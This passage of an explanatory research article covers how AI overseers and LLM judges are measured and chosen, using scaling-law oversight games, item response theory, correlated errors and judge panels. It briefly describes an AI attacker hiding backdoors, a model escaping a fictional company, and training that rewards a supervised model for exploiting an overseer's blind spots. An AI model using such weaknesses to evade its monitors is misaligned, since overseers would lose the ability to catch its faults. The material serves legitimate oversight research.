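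Lu and colleagues suggest another reason why self-checking adds so little. Newer models often check their work while solving a problem, so a further check by the same model may repeat one it has already made. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

The gains were largest in mathematics and logic. This fits the idea that checking helps most where it can be simpler than solving, as with Sudoku.

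### Predicting oversight from general skill

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how well an overseer would do from its general skill. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an attacker that tries to defeat it. Each model gets an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength from chess, for each role. The overseer's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two ratings:

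P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_attacker − E_overseer) / 400))

When the overseer and attacker have equal ratings, each wins half the time. An overseer rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

A model's rating in a game depends on its general skill, g, which Engels and colleagues took from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between models' answers. They assume that skill at the game follows a line with three straight parts:

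- E = E₁ when g is below g₁
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
- E = E₂ when g is above g₂

A model whose general skill is below g₁ can't really play the game, so small improvements don't change its rating. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general skill adds α points to its rating. Above g₂, more skill doesn't help, just as two perfect players of noughts and crosses will always draw. Both plateaus appeared in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy.

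The researchers then ran four games meant to resemble oversight. In Mafia, players try to identify a secret enemy among them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, an attacker hides harmful behaviour in a program that still passes its tests. In Wargames, a model playing an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while another model tries to stop it.

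They used the fitted ratings to estimate the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose an overseer has a 600-point advantage over an attacker with the same general skill, and each player's skill at the game rises by one point for every point of general skill. Against an attacker with 400 points more general skill, the overseer has a 200-point advantage and wins 76% of the time. With an intermediate model halfway between them, the overseer in each step has a 400-point advantage and a 91% chance of success, so both steps succeed 83% of the time. But if the overseer had no advantage at equal general skill, adding the intermediate model would lower the chance of success from 9% to 6%.

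The table shows the estimates for a 400-point gap in general skill, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | Which side gains more from general skill | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Attacker | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is far higher than the rates for the other games, but it is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. In the other games, a random player almost never wins. All four figures are extrapolations from the fitted lines, assuming that neither side reaches a plateau. The researchers had pairs of models play each game but did not run a whole sequence in which one overseer's success determined which model it could trust next.

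### What a single skill score leaves out

Engels and colleagues' method allows a model to be better at one game than at another, but it predicts the same rating in any given game for all models with the same general skill. It therefore can't distinguish a suitable overseer from a model that is equally capable overall but weak at the abilities the job requires.

A rating for a specific job can also hide an overseer's weaknesses at parts of that job. Suppose an overseer catches 95% of backdoors of each of nine kinds but only 5% of a tenth kind, and all ten kinds are equally common. It catches 86% overall, equivalent to an advantage of about 315 Elo points. If an attacker discovers the weakness and uses only the tenth kind, the overseer catches 5%, equivalent to a disadvantage of about 512 points. An honest supervised model would not look for the weakness, but training could still lead it to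 write backdoors of the tenth kind if the overseer's verdicts set the reward.

Multiplying the chances of success at each step of nested oversight also assumes that the steps are independent. If the intermediate models all have the same weakness, a fault that gets past one may get past them all. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors more or less likely to accumulate.

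The games also suggest that a model's strength can affect deliberate sabotage and honest mistakes differently. Stronger attackers won more often in Backdoor Code, but mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to deceive the overseer than those of weaker models. In *Variation in Verification*, however, stronger models' honest errors were much harder to catch. An overseer's success at catching planted faults may therefore be a poor guide to how many ordinary mistakes it will miss.

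### Scoring overseers with item response theory

Instead of inferring an overseer's skill from a general score, we can apply item response theory directly to its verdicts on cases whose correct verdict is known. To keep skill separate from leniency, we can estimate one ability on faulty work and another on sound work:

P(reject a faulty case) = σ(θ_F − b)

P(accept a sound case) = σ(θ_S − b)

One simple way to relate the two is to assume that skill, s, raises both abilities, and that leniency, c, lowers the first and raises the second by the same amount. Then θ_F = s − c and θ_S = s + c. Skill is the average of the two abilities, and leniency is half the difference between them. For example, these two overseers have the same skill and judge equal numbers of faulty and sound cases, all with a difficulty of 0:

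| | Balanced overseer (s = 1, c = 0) | Lenient overseer (s = 1, c = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty cases rejected | 73% | 27% |
| Sound cases accepted | 73% | 95% |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 61% |

An analysis that models only one ability would estimate the lenient overseer's ability at about 0.45 and predict a miss rate of 39%, but the true rate is 73%. The two abilities need separate scales, each with its own zero. A leniency of 0 usually means average for the overseers in the analysis, so only the miss rate will show whether they are all too lenient.

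In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) ran such an analysis, though they estimated only one ability for each grader. They had 17 open-weight models grade students' science answers that experts had already sorted into five categories, including "correct", "contradictory" and "partially correct". They used a Rasch model with an extra term for each grader's performance on each question, because several answers to the same question are not independent evidence.

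When the researchers split the student answers into two halves, the graders' estimated abilities on each half correlated at 0.99 or more. The estimated difficulties of the answers were less certain. They correlated at only 0.79 when the researchers split the graders instead, which is not surprising with eight or nine graders in each half.

Among graders with similar overall scores, accuracy fell at different rates as the answers became harder to grade. In one dataset, OpenChat-3.5 correctly graded 67.2% of the second-hardest fifth of answers, while Llama-3.1-8B got almost none right. Every grader had very low accuracy on the hardest fifth, partly because that fifth was defined as the answers most graders got wrong. As answers got harder, graders more often chose "partially correct" for work that was fully right or contradicted the reference answer. They also often marked partially correct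 work as fully correct. Estimating each grader's ability separately on faulty and sound work would show how much of this was leniency.

### Judges that give ratings

Many judges return a score from 1 to 5 instead of a verdict. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, studied seven such judges with the graded response model, an extension of the two-parameter model. The chance that a judge gives at least a rating of k is:

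P(rating ≥ k) = σ(a(q − b_k))

Here q is the quality of the work being judged, which replaces the test-taker's ability. Each rating k has its own threshold, b_k. The parameter a measures how sharply the judge's ratings respond to quality.

Each judge rated the same texts or images using its original prompt and three variations containing typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. The researchers then tested whether the judge's consistency varied by no more than 10% across the prompts, and whether its reliability was at least 0.7. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variance in the quality estimates came from differences between the texts or images, and the rest came from uncertainty.

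No judge passed both tests on all 20 rating criteria. GPT-4o passed on six, including the relevance of summaries and the helpfulness of responses, but failed on the coherence of summaries. None of the seven judges passed on any of the six image criteria. Their reliability on these criteria was high (0.80 to 0.96), but small changes to the prompt affected their results too much. In one image-editing task, the quality implied by the judges' ratings sometimes fell as people's ratings rose, so the judges may have been assessing something different from what people assessed.

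These tests measure whether a judge's ratings are consistent, not whether they are correct, so a judge that always overlooked the same kind of fault could pass both.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people and models find the same cases hard to judge. It compared eight people with 17 open-weight models, each rating 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. A statistical model predicted the ratings from the quality of the summaries, the strictness of the raters and how hard each criterion was to score well on. A case counted as hard if its ratings were unusually far from those predictions.

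The models' estimates of summary quality correlated with people's at 0.37, but their estimates of which cases were hard correlated at only 0.15. The gap remained when the researchers compared three human experts with the seven largest models, so small models and inexperienced people don't fully explain it. In that comparison, the rank correlation was 0.69 for quality and 0.09 for hardness.

Models and people differed most on consistency, which is whether the source article supports the claims in the summary. About 75% of these cases were hard for models and 51% for people. This is worrying for oversight because overseers often check claims against a source. For coherence, 35% of cases were hard for models and 57% for people. These percentages are not error rates, because a case can also count as hard when raters disagree about the standard.

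### Reliability figures that describe the test

A reliability figure can depend more on the work being judged than on the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked each of 210 short science answers against a list of ten claims that a full answer would contain. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. Thirty of the judge's outputs were unusable. On the other 180 answers, the judge gave the wrong verdict on 4.72% of the claims.

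KR-20, a common reliability statistic, measures how consistently a test's items rank the test-takers. Here the test-takers are science answers and the items are claims. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts, so a perfect judge would have scored almost the same. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. Zhu found that a perfect judge would also score below the maximum on two other reliability statistics.

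A judge's measured reliability depends partly on how much the texts it rates differ in quality. Suppose its quality estimates have an error variance of 0.3. If the variance between texts is 1.2, its reliability is 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8. If the texts are more alike and their variance is 0.3, the same judge's reliability is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. Choi and colleagues take any reliability under 0.7 to suggest that the model is basically not capable of judging, but as Zhu points out, whether a judge reaches that cut-off depends partly on the choice of texts. Choi and colleagues' comparison of different prompts does measure something about the judge.

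Haiku's overall error rate against known answers was 4.72%, which doesn't show how uneven its errors were. It accepted 10.4% of the claims that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so nearly all its errors were lenient. Five of the 130 checklist entries accounted for 25 of its 85 errors.

### A person-fit test for verdicts

Separate error rates still don't show whether an overseer fails on cases that other overseers find easy. Person-fit statistics such as l_z could help show this, but no published study seems to have applied them to overseers' verdicts on work with known faults.

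The closest research uses fit statistics to screen people or models that give ratings. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of second-language writing, only 12 of 80 raters had acceptable infit on every aspect of the writing. In a study of summaries, Cong and colleagues removed raters whose infit or outfit fell outside 0.5 to 1.5, and the results stayed much the same. *Toward Scalable Audio Description Quality Control* (2026) found only occasional misfit among people, but more systematic misfit among models that process images and text, which varied by model. Misfit in ratings may mean only that a rater disagrees with the others, whereas known faults make it possible to tell whether the overseer was wrong.

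A study of verdicts would begin with several hundred faulty and sound cases from the supervised model's real work, with correct verdicts established by experts or reliable tests. Planted faults are easier to obtain, but they should only supplement the model's natural mistakes, which may be easier or harder to detect. The set should also include pairs of near-identical cases, because l_z alone won't show when an overseer accepts one version and rejects the other.

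The researchers would then use other overseers' verdicts to estimate how hard each case is to judge, separately for faulty and sound work. They could not use the difficulty of the original problem instead, because Zhou and colleagues found no consistent relation between a problem's difficulty and the chance of catching a wrong answer. The 17 models in the study of student answers were too few for precise estimates. A hundred or more models from different families would be much better, and people's judgments of which faults are obvious would help reveal weaknesses that all the overseers share.

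Suppose 50 of the faulty cases have a difficulty of −2, the other 50 have a difficulty of 1, and every case has a discrimination of 1. Two overseers that each catch 73 faults could have very different values of l_z:

| | Consistent overseer | Inconsistent overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy faults caught | 48 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Hard faults caught | 25 of 50 | 33 of 50 |
| Overall miss rate | 27% | 27% |
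| Estimated ability | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| l_z | 0.2 | −5.1 |

The inconsistent overseer misses 20% of the easy faults, compared with 4% for the other. If people recheck only the cases that are hard for overseers, the inconsistent overseer will let through five times as many faults as the other.

The cut-off for l_z should come from simulated overseers that fit the statistical model, with difficulties estimated as in the real study. To measure how often the test detects a weakness, the researchers could instruct some overseers to ignore one type of fault, much as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to change their behaviour in one category of harm.

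With very many cases, even trivial inconsistencies become statistically significant, so the researchers should also report infit and outfit. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) preferred these two statistics to standardised ones for samples of more than 1,000 respondents. Infit and outfit are also easier to interpret. According to *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), a value of 1.2 means that the answers vary 20% more than the model predicts, although researchers disagree on the acceptable range.

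The most important test would be to predict how many easy faults each overseer will miss in new cases, first from its estimated ability alone and then from its ability and l_z together. If l_z improves the prediction, it could help identify unsuitable overseers before they are put to work. The researchers should also compare l_z with a simpler predictor, the overseer's miss rate on the easy faults in the original set. If that rate predicts misses equally well, there is little reason to use l_z for this purpose.

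## What if the overseer and the model it checks make the same mistakes?

An overseer only needs to catch the mistakes the supervised model makes, so its value depends on how its weak points overlap with that model's, as well as on how many it has. Suppose Overseer C misses 10% of date errors and 90% of arithmetic errors, and Overseer D does the reverse. Each misses half the errors on a test with equal numbers of both. But if the supervised model makes 90 date errors and 10 arithmetic errors, Overseer C misses 18 of the 100 and Overseer D misses 82. Overseer D would be the better choice for a model that makes mostly arithmetic errors.

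### The cost of shared errors

When two models both accept the same false claim, neither gives any sign of a problem. Gorbett and colleagues call this false agreement and calculate its rate from three quantities:

False agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The product p₁p₂ is the share of false claims that both would accept if their errors were independent. The other term is the covariance of the errors, which equals ρ times the two standard deviations.

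Suppose the supervised model accepts 10% of false claims and the overseer accepts 5%:

| Correlation between errors | False agreement | Share of the supervised model's errors that the overseer misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 25% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 50% |

False agreement cannot exceed 5%, because the overseer accepts no more false claims than that. Even at 5%, the correlation between the two models' errors stays below 1, because the supervised model also makes errors that the overseer does not.

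In a test on a general set of false claims, this overseer would miss 5%. But if the correlation between the two models' errors is 0.3, it misses 25% of the false claims that the supervised model accepts. The formula applies when the two models judge the same claims separately. A real overseer often sees the supervised model's reasoning as well, which might expose the error or make it more convincing.

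### How similar are models' mistakes?

Models from different developers make the same mistakes more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the second, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models agreed more on their errors when they came from the same developer. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different developers.

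Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 prediction questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Overall agreement is a poor measure of similarity, since two accurate models agree mostly by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA):

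CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would pick the same option if each sampled its answer from the probabilities it gives the options. Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors fell on random questions and random wrong options. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree 0.8² + 0.2²/3 ≈ 65% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their CAPA is about 0.42.

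Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether model judges give higher scores to models like themselves. Nine judges marked 39 models' free-text answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model answered 51% correctly and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

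Across all the models, a model's similarity to the judge had an average correlation of 0.84 with the score the judge gave it. After controlling for the models' real accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. This can happen even if the judge doesn't prefer familiar-sounding answers, because a judge that has the same misconception as another model will mark that model's mistake as correct.

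Both measures compare models' answers, which are only a rough guide to which mistakes they would miss when checking. A model that would make a mistake might still notice it in another model's work, for example by running the code.

Similarity also seems to limit how much a strong model can learn from a weaker one. Goel and colleagues trained models on labels from somewhat smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, while the smaller models, which had already trained on the tasks, scored 79.2%. The gain was bigger on tasks where the two models had been less similar, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. The correlation weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in the models' accuracy.

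One explanation is that the supervisors passed on knowledge that the larger models lacked. To test this, the researchers also trained the larger models on correct labels. On questions that the models trained on correct labels got wrong but the weak supervisors got right, the models trained on the supervisors' labels were right 42% of the time. Some of those answers could have been lucky guesses, but the result suggests that a less capable overseer can be useful if it knows things the stronger model doesn't.

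The study's most worrying result is that more capable models were more alike. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Wrong answer keys might explain part of this trend. As models improve, faulty questions make up a larger share of their remaining "errors", and good models will often give the same correct answer where the key is wrong. Repeating the analysis on questions that people had carefully checked would show how much of the trend remains.

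### Do newer models share errors too?

Newer models still share many errors, but the evidence that models are becoming more similar is indirect. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This shows that shared errors are common in at least one specialised field, but not whether they have become more common.

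Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, compare models of different ages. They asked 18 models to rank the sentences in 120 web documents by importance, then measured how much two models' top choices overlapped beyond what the position and length of the sentences would predict. This excess overlap was 5.6% of the chosen sentences for two models from 2024, 17.8% for two from 2026, and 4.0% for two human readers. The result fits the trend Goel and colleagues found, but it is not evidence about errors, because no choice of important sentences is right or wrong. The study also could not separate the effects of a model's age and size.

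Some of the strongest models still make quite different mistakes, as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did on the programming tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*. So the similarity of mistakes needs to be measured for each pair of models and each kind of work.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false, but often nobody knows this for the work that most needs an overseer. Gorbett and colleagues partly solve this problem by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they have made the same error. The share of pairs on which this happens, which the researchers call the consistency floor, is a lower bound on false agreement.

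The floor misses errors that involve no contradiction. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6% although false agreement is 10%. In the other four, both models reject the true claim. Their verdicts then look just like those of two models that are both right, so nobody can detect these errors from the verdicts alone.

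Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters on five datasets, four of which had suitable pairs of claims. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the floor on false agreement accounted for 30–78% of the actual false agreement, depending on the dataset. On three of the datasets, 8–37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the floor was only 2–11%.

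The floor is least informative for the models we would most want to use. A model that has learned to answer opposite claims consistently rarely contradicts itself, so its floor will be close to zero however many errors it shares with another model. A low floor is therefore not a reason to trust a pair of models, although a high one is a good reason not to pair them. The method also fails if two supposedly opposite claims are both true or both false, which could easily happen when a model writes the opposites.

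The researchers also looked for ways to choose which jointly accepted claims people should recheck. They trained a probe on each model's internal state to predict whether a claim was true, then ranked the claims by the less certain probe's distance from its decision boundary. Among the least certain 10%, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all the claims that both probes accepted. Rechecking those claims first would find more than twice as many errors as rechecking the same number at random, but would still miss most of the shared errors.

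### Does a different model family help?

Choosing an overseer from a different model family did very little to avoid shared errors in this study. With one type of probe, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families, but false agreement hardly changed, at 9.8% and 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement was slightly higher for models from different families (8.9%) than for models from the same family (8.4%). False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% among individual pairs, so family is a poor guide to whether a particular pair is suitable.

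The formula shows why the benefit is small. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. About half of the false agreement in the study came from the p₁p₂ term, which doesn't depend on the correlation.

Higher accuracy also explains why the probes shared fewer errors than the models' own answers. Using the probes' verdicts instead of the answers cut false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%. Most of that drop came from the part expected from independent errors, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%. The part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

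Lu and colleagues found a clearer advantage for overseers from other families. They also found that checking helped less when the two models' solutions were more alike. The two studies' results probably differ partly because Lu and colleagues' overseers judged solutions that the other models had written, while Gorbett and colleagues' models judged fixed claims from existing datasets. Gorbett and colleagues acknowledge that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output. An overseer from a different family may therefore help more in real oversight than their results suggest, especially when it replaces a model checking its own work.

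### Panels of judges

Another common approach is to let several models vote, in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In three of the four tests, the judges decided how two statements relate, for example whether one follows from the other. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted the majority answer as correct. The fourth test, RewardBench, asks which of two responses is better.

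To measure how much information the panel provides, Kohli used a formula from survey sampling, in which k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between their errors:

Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

On the first test, φ̄ was 0.391, so averaging the nine judges' votes reduced random error only as much as averaging 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 independent votes would. Adding judges with the same correlation would not help much, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6 independent votes.

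| Test | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted accuracy if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Comparing the panel with the best judge understates the panel's value a little, because finding the best judge requires the correct answers. On MNLI, the average judge was right about 67.5% of the time, so the panel was 4.5 percentage points better than a judge chosen at random. A panel can therefore protect against choosing a poor judge when nobody has the data to compare judges.

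Many of the items in the first three tests are also ambiguous, and some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the human majority. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Sending only disputed cases to human reviewers would miss all of these errors.

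Choosing judges from different families did not solve the problem here either. The three most correlated pairs all came from different developers, and a panel with the best judge from each of the seven families was worth only 1.93 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

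Average correlation is also a limited measure of a panel. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often three or more models are all wrong together. The table shows two panels of three overseers, each tested on four equally common faults.

| Fault | Overseers in Panel 1 that miss it | Overseers in Panel 2 that miss it |
|---|---|---|
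| 1 | None | All three |
| 2 | Second and third | First only |
| 3 | First and third | Second only |
| 4 | First and second | Third only |

In both panels, each overseer misses half the faults, and the correlation between any two overseers' errors is exactly 0. In Panel 1, at least one overseer catches each fault. But all three overseers in Panel 2 miss the first fault, so no way of combining their verdicts would catch it.

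In Chen's tests, all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Correlations between pairs of models implied a rate of only about 2%. On 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model got each question right when the questions were multiple choice, but all the models failed 10 of them when they had to write their own answers. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate shared failures in open-ended work, since models can guess the right option.

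If at least one overseer on a panel catches each fault, the panel could reject any work that a member rejects. This prevents a majority from overruling the one overseer that noticed a fault, but it also produces more false alarms. Five overseers that each wrongly reject 5% of sound work would together reject about 23% of it if their false alarms were independent.

A panel with more varied members does somewhat better. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, developed a way to find such members without an answer key. They collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file-compression program compressed two models' responses together. Responses that compress better together than separately share patterns in how they arrange text. They adjusted this measure for the responses' length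 and the characters used.

Pairs of models with less similar responses shared fewer wrong answers on ten other benchmarks. The relation was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Tieman and Markou then selected the most varied five-model panels and compared them with equally capable panels. Under majority voting, the varied panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, and the others gave 12.7. The improvement may be small because there was little variety to choose from, even among models from 20 providers.

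### When accuracy matters more than independence

A less accurate overseer can be better if it shares fewer errors with the supervised model. In the earlier example, the overseer accepts 5% of false claims, the supervised model accepts 10%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. An overseer that accepts 10% of false claims would have less false agreement with the supervised model only if the correlation were below 0.16, and one that accepts 20% would need a correlation below 0.04. These drops from 0.3 are large compared with the average gap of 0.10 or less between same-family and cross-family pairs in Gorbett and colleagues' study. An overseer that makes half as many errors as another will therefore usually be the better choice, unless there is direct evidence that it shares far more of them with the supervised model.

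Independence between the overseer's errors and the supervised model's errors matters more as the supervised model improves. The next table shows the share of the supervised model's errors that the overseer misses, both originally and after halving either the overseer's error rate or its correlation with the supervised model.

| False claims the supervised model accepts | Original overseer | Half the error rate | Half the correlation |
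|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 12% | 12% |
| 10% | 25% | 17% | 15% |
| 1% | 70% | 49% | 38% |

With a supervised model that accepts only 1% of false claims, the original overseer misses 70% of the errors, and halving the correlation helps more than halving the error rate. Fewer errors get through in total than with a weaker supervised model, but the overseer catches a much smaller share of the errors the model makes. The calculation assumes that the correlation stays the same as the supervised model improves, which may not be true. Still, it may explain why overseers in *Variation in Verification* missed so many more of the errors made by stronger models.

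Experiments with voting also suggest that independence is most useful among models of similar accuracy. Chen tried every combination of three models from a pool of 15 on a difficult benchmark. On average, a majority vote was 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. But three different models of similar accuracy did better than three answers from the best single model, by an average of 2.7 points. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models, compared with 0.80 between repeated answers from the same model.

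An additional overseer should be judged by how much it adds to the ones already in place. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) builds a panel by repeatedly adding the model whose answers provide the most new information about the correct answers. On three datasets, this method did better than the paper's other selection methods at the same cost. It needs labelled examples, whereas Tieman and Markou's method needs only the models' responses.

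The simplest way to test a single overseer is to measure how often it misses real errors by the supervised model. This miss rate reflects both the overseer's accuracy and any errors the two models share. Person-fit statistics calibrated on other models could overlook a weakness that the overseer and the supervised model have in common. The test should also measure how often the overseer rejects sound work, because an overseer that rejects everything would miss no errors.

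If the overseer's verdicts set rewards, training favours errors that the overseer accepts, so a miss rate measured before training may soon be out of date. As training continues, someone who can find errors without relying on the overseer would need to retest it on the supervised model's new errors.

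## When should a model be given an oversight task?

An overseer's miss rate can differ greatly between kinds of work, so it makes sense to decide separately for each kind whether to use it. Each decision covers one cell, a combination of task type and difficulty band for which people test the overseer separately. Short changes to a payments program might be one cell, and long changes to it another. The difficulty band has to be based on something people can see before the review, such as the work's length or a rating of its demands, because nobody knows how subtle a fault is until someone has found it.

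### Comparing costs within a cell

Suppose 2% of the outputs in a cell are faulty and a missed fault costs $5,000. A person charges $15 to review an output and misses 5% of the faults. Those misses add 0.02 × 0.05 × $5,000 = $5, so human review costs $20 per output. If an overseer has a negligible running cost and a miss rate of *m*, it costs 0.02 × *m* × $5,000 = $100*m* per output. That is $10 at a 10% miss rate and $30 at 30%, so only the overseer with the 10% miss rate should replace the person.

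More generally, let *p* be the share of outputs that are faulty, *C* the cost of a missed fault, *h* the price of a human review and *m*ₕ the human miss rate. The overseer is cheaper if:

*m* < *m*ₕ + *h* / (*pC*)

Here the break-even miss rate is 5% + 15/100 = 20%. If a missed fault cost $50,000, the break-even rate would be 6.5%. If faults were ten times rarer, leaving outputs unchecked would cost an average of $10 each, less than the $15 fee for human review, so human review would not be worth buying however bad the overseer was.

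Relying on a model's average miss rate can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the model misses 10% of faults in one cell and 30% in another, and half the outputs come from each. Using the model for both cells costs $20 per output, the same as using people for both. Using the model for the first cell and people for the second costs $15.

A model that is too weak to replace a human overseer may still be worth running alongside one. The last column of this table assumes that a fault goes undetected only if both the model and the person miss it, and that their misses are independent.

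| Overseer's miss rate | Overseer alone | Person alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10.00 | $20.00 | $15.50 |
| 30% | $30.00 | $20.00 | $16.50 |

If the person and the overseer tend to miss the same faults, the saving in the second row shrinks. It could become a loss if reviewers check less carefully because a model has already approved the work.

These figures leave out false alarms. Suppose the overseer with the 10% miss rate also rejects 10% of sound outputs, and a person reviews everything it rejects. These reviews cost an extra $1.74 per output. The person will also wrongly clear 5% of the faults that the overseer caught, which adds $4.50. The total is $16.24, still less than $20. If the overseer rejected half of the sound outputs, the total would be $22.12, and it would be cheaper for people to do all the checking.

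### How many faulty cases a test needs

An overseer with a true miss rate of *m* catches *n* faults in a row with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. At a miss rate of 1%, this probability first drops below 5% at 299 faults. So showing with 95% confidence that a miss rate is below 1% takes 299 faulty cases without a miss, and doing this for each of 20 cells takes 5,980.

Even then, the 95% applies to each cell separately. If the true miss rate were exactly 1% in all 20 cells, the chance of at least one passing would be about 64%. To keep the chance of any wrong pass below 5%, each cell's chance of wrongly passing must be at most 0.25%, which takes 597 cases per cell, or 11,940 in all.

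Good overseers will often fail such a strict test. An overseer with a true miss rate of 0.5% would catch all 299 faults only 22% of the time. A test that allows one miss needs 473 faults.

Natural faults are also expensive to collect. At a fault rate of 2%, finding 299 of them means reviewing about 15,000 outputs. At $15 per output, that costs more than $220,000 for one cell.

The cost rule can greatly reduce this burden because it shows how low the miss rate has to be. With a break-even rate of 20%, a tester could use 100 faulty cases and pass the overseer if it misses at most 13. An overseer with a true miss rate of 20% would pass less than 5% of the time, and one with a miss rate of 10% would pass about 88% of the time. Testing twenty cells this way would take 2,000 faulty cases, or fewer if the tester stops each test at the fourteenth miss. An overseer that misses 60% of faults would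 reach that point after about 23 cases.

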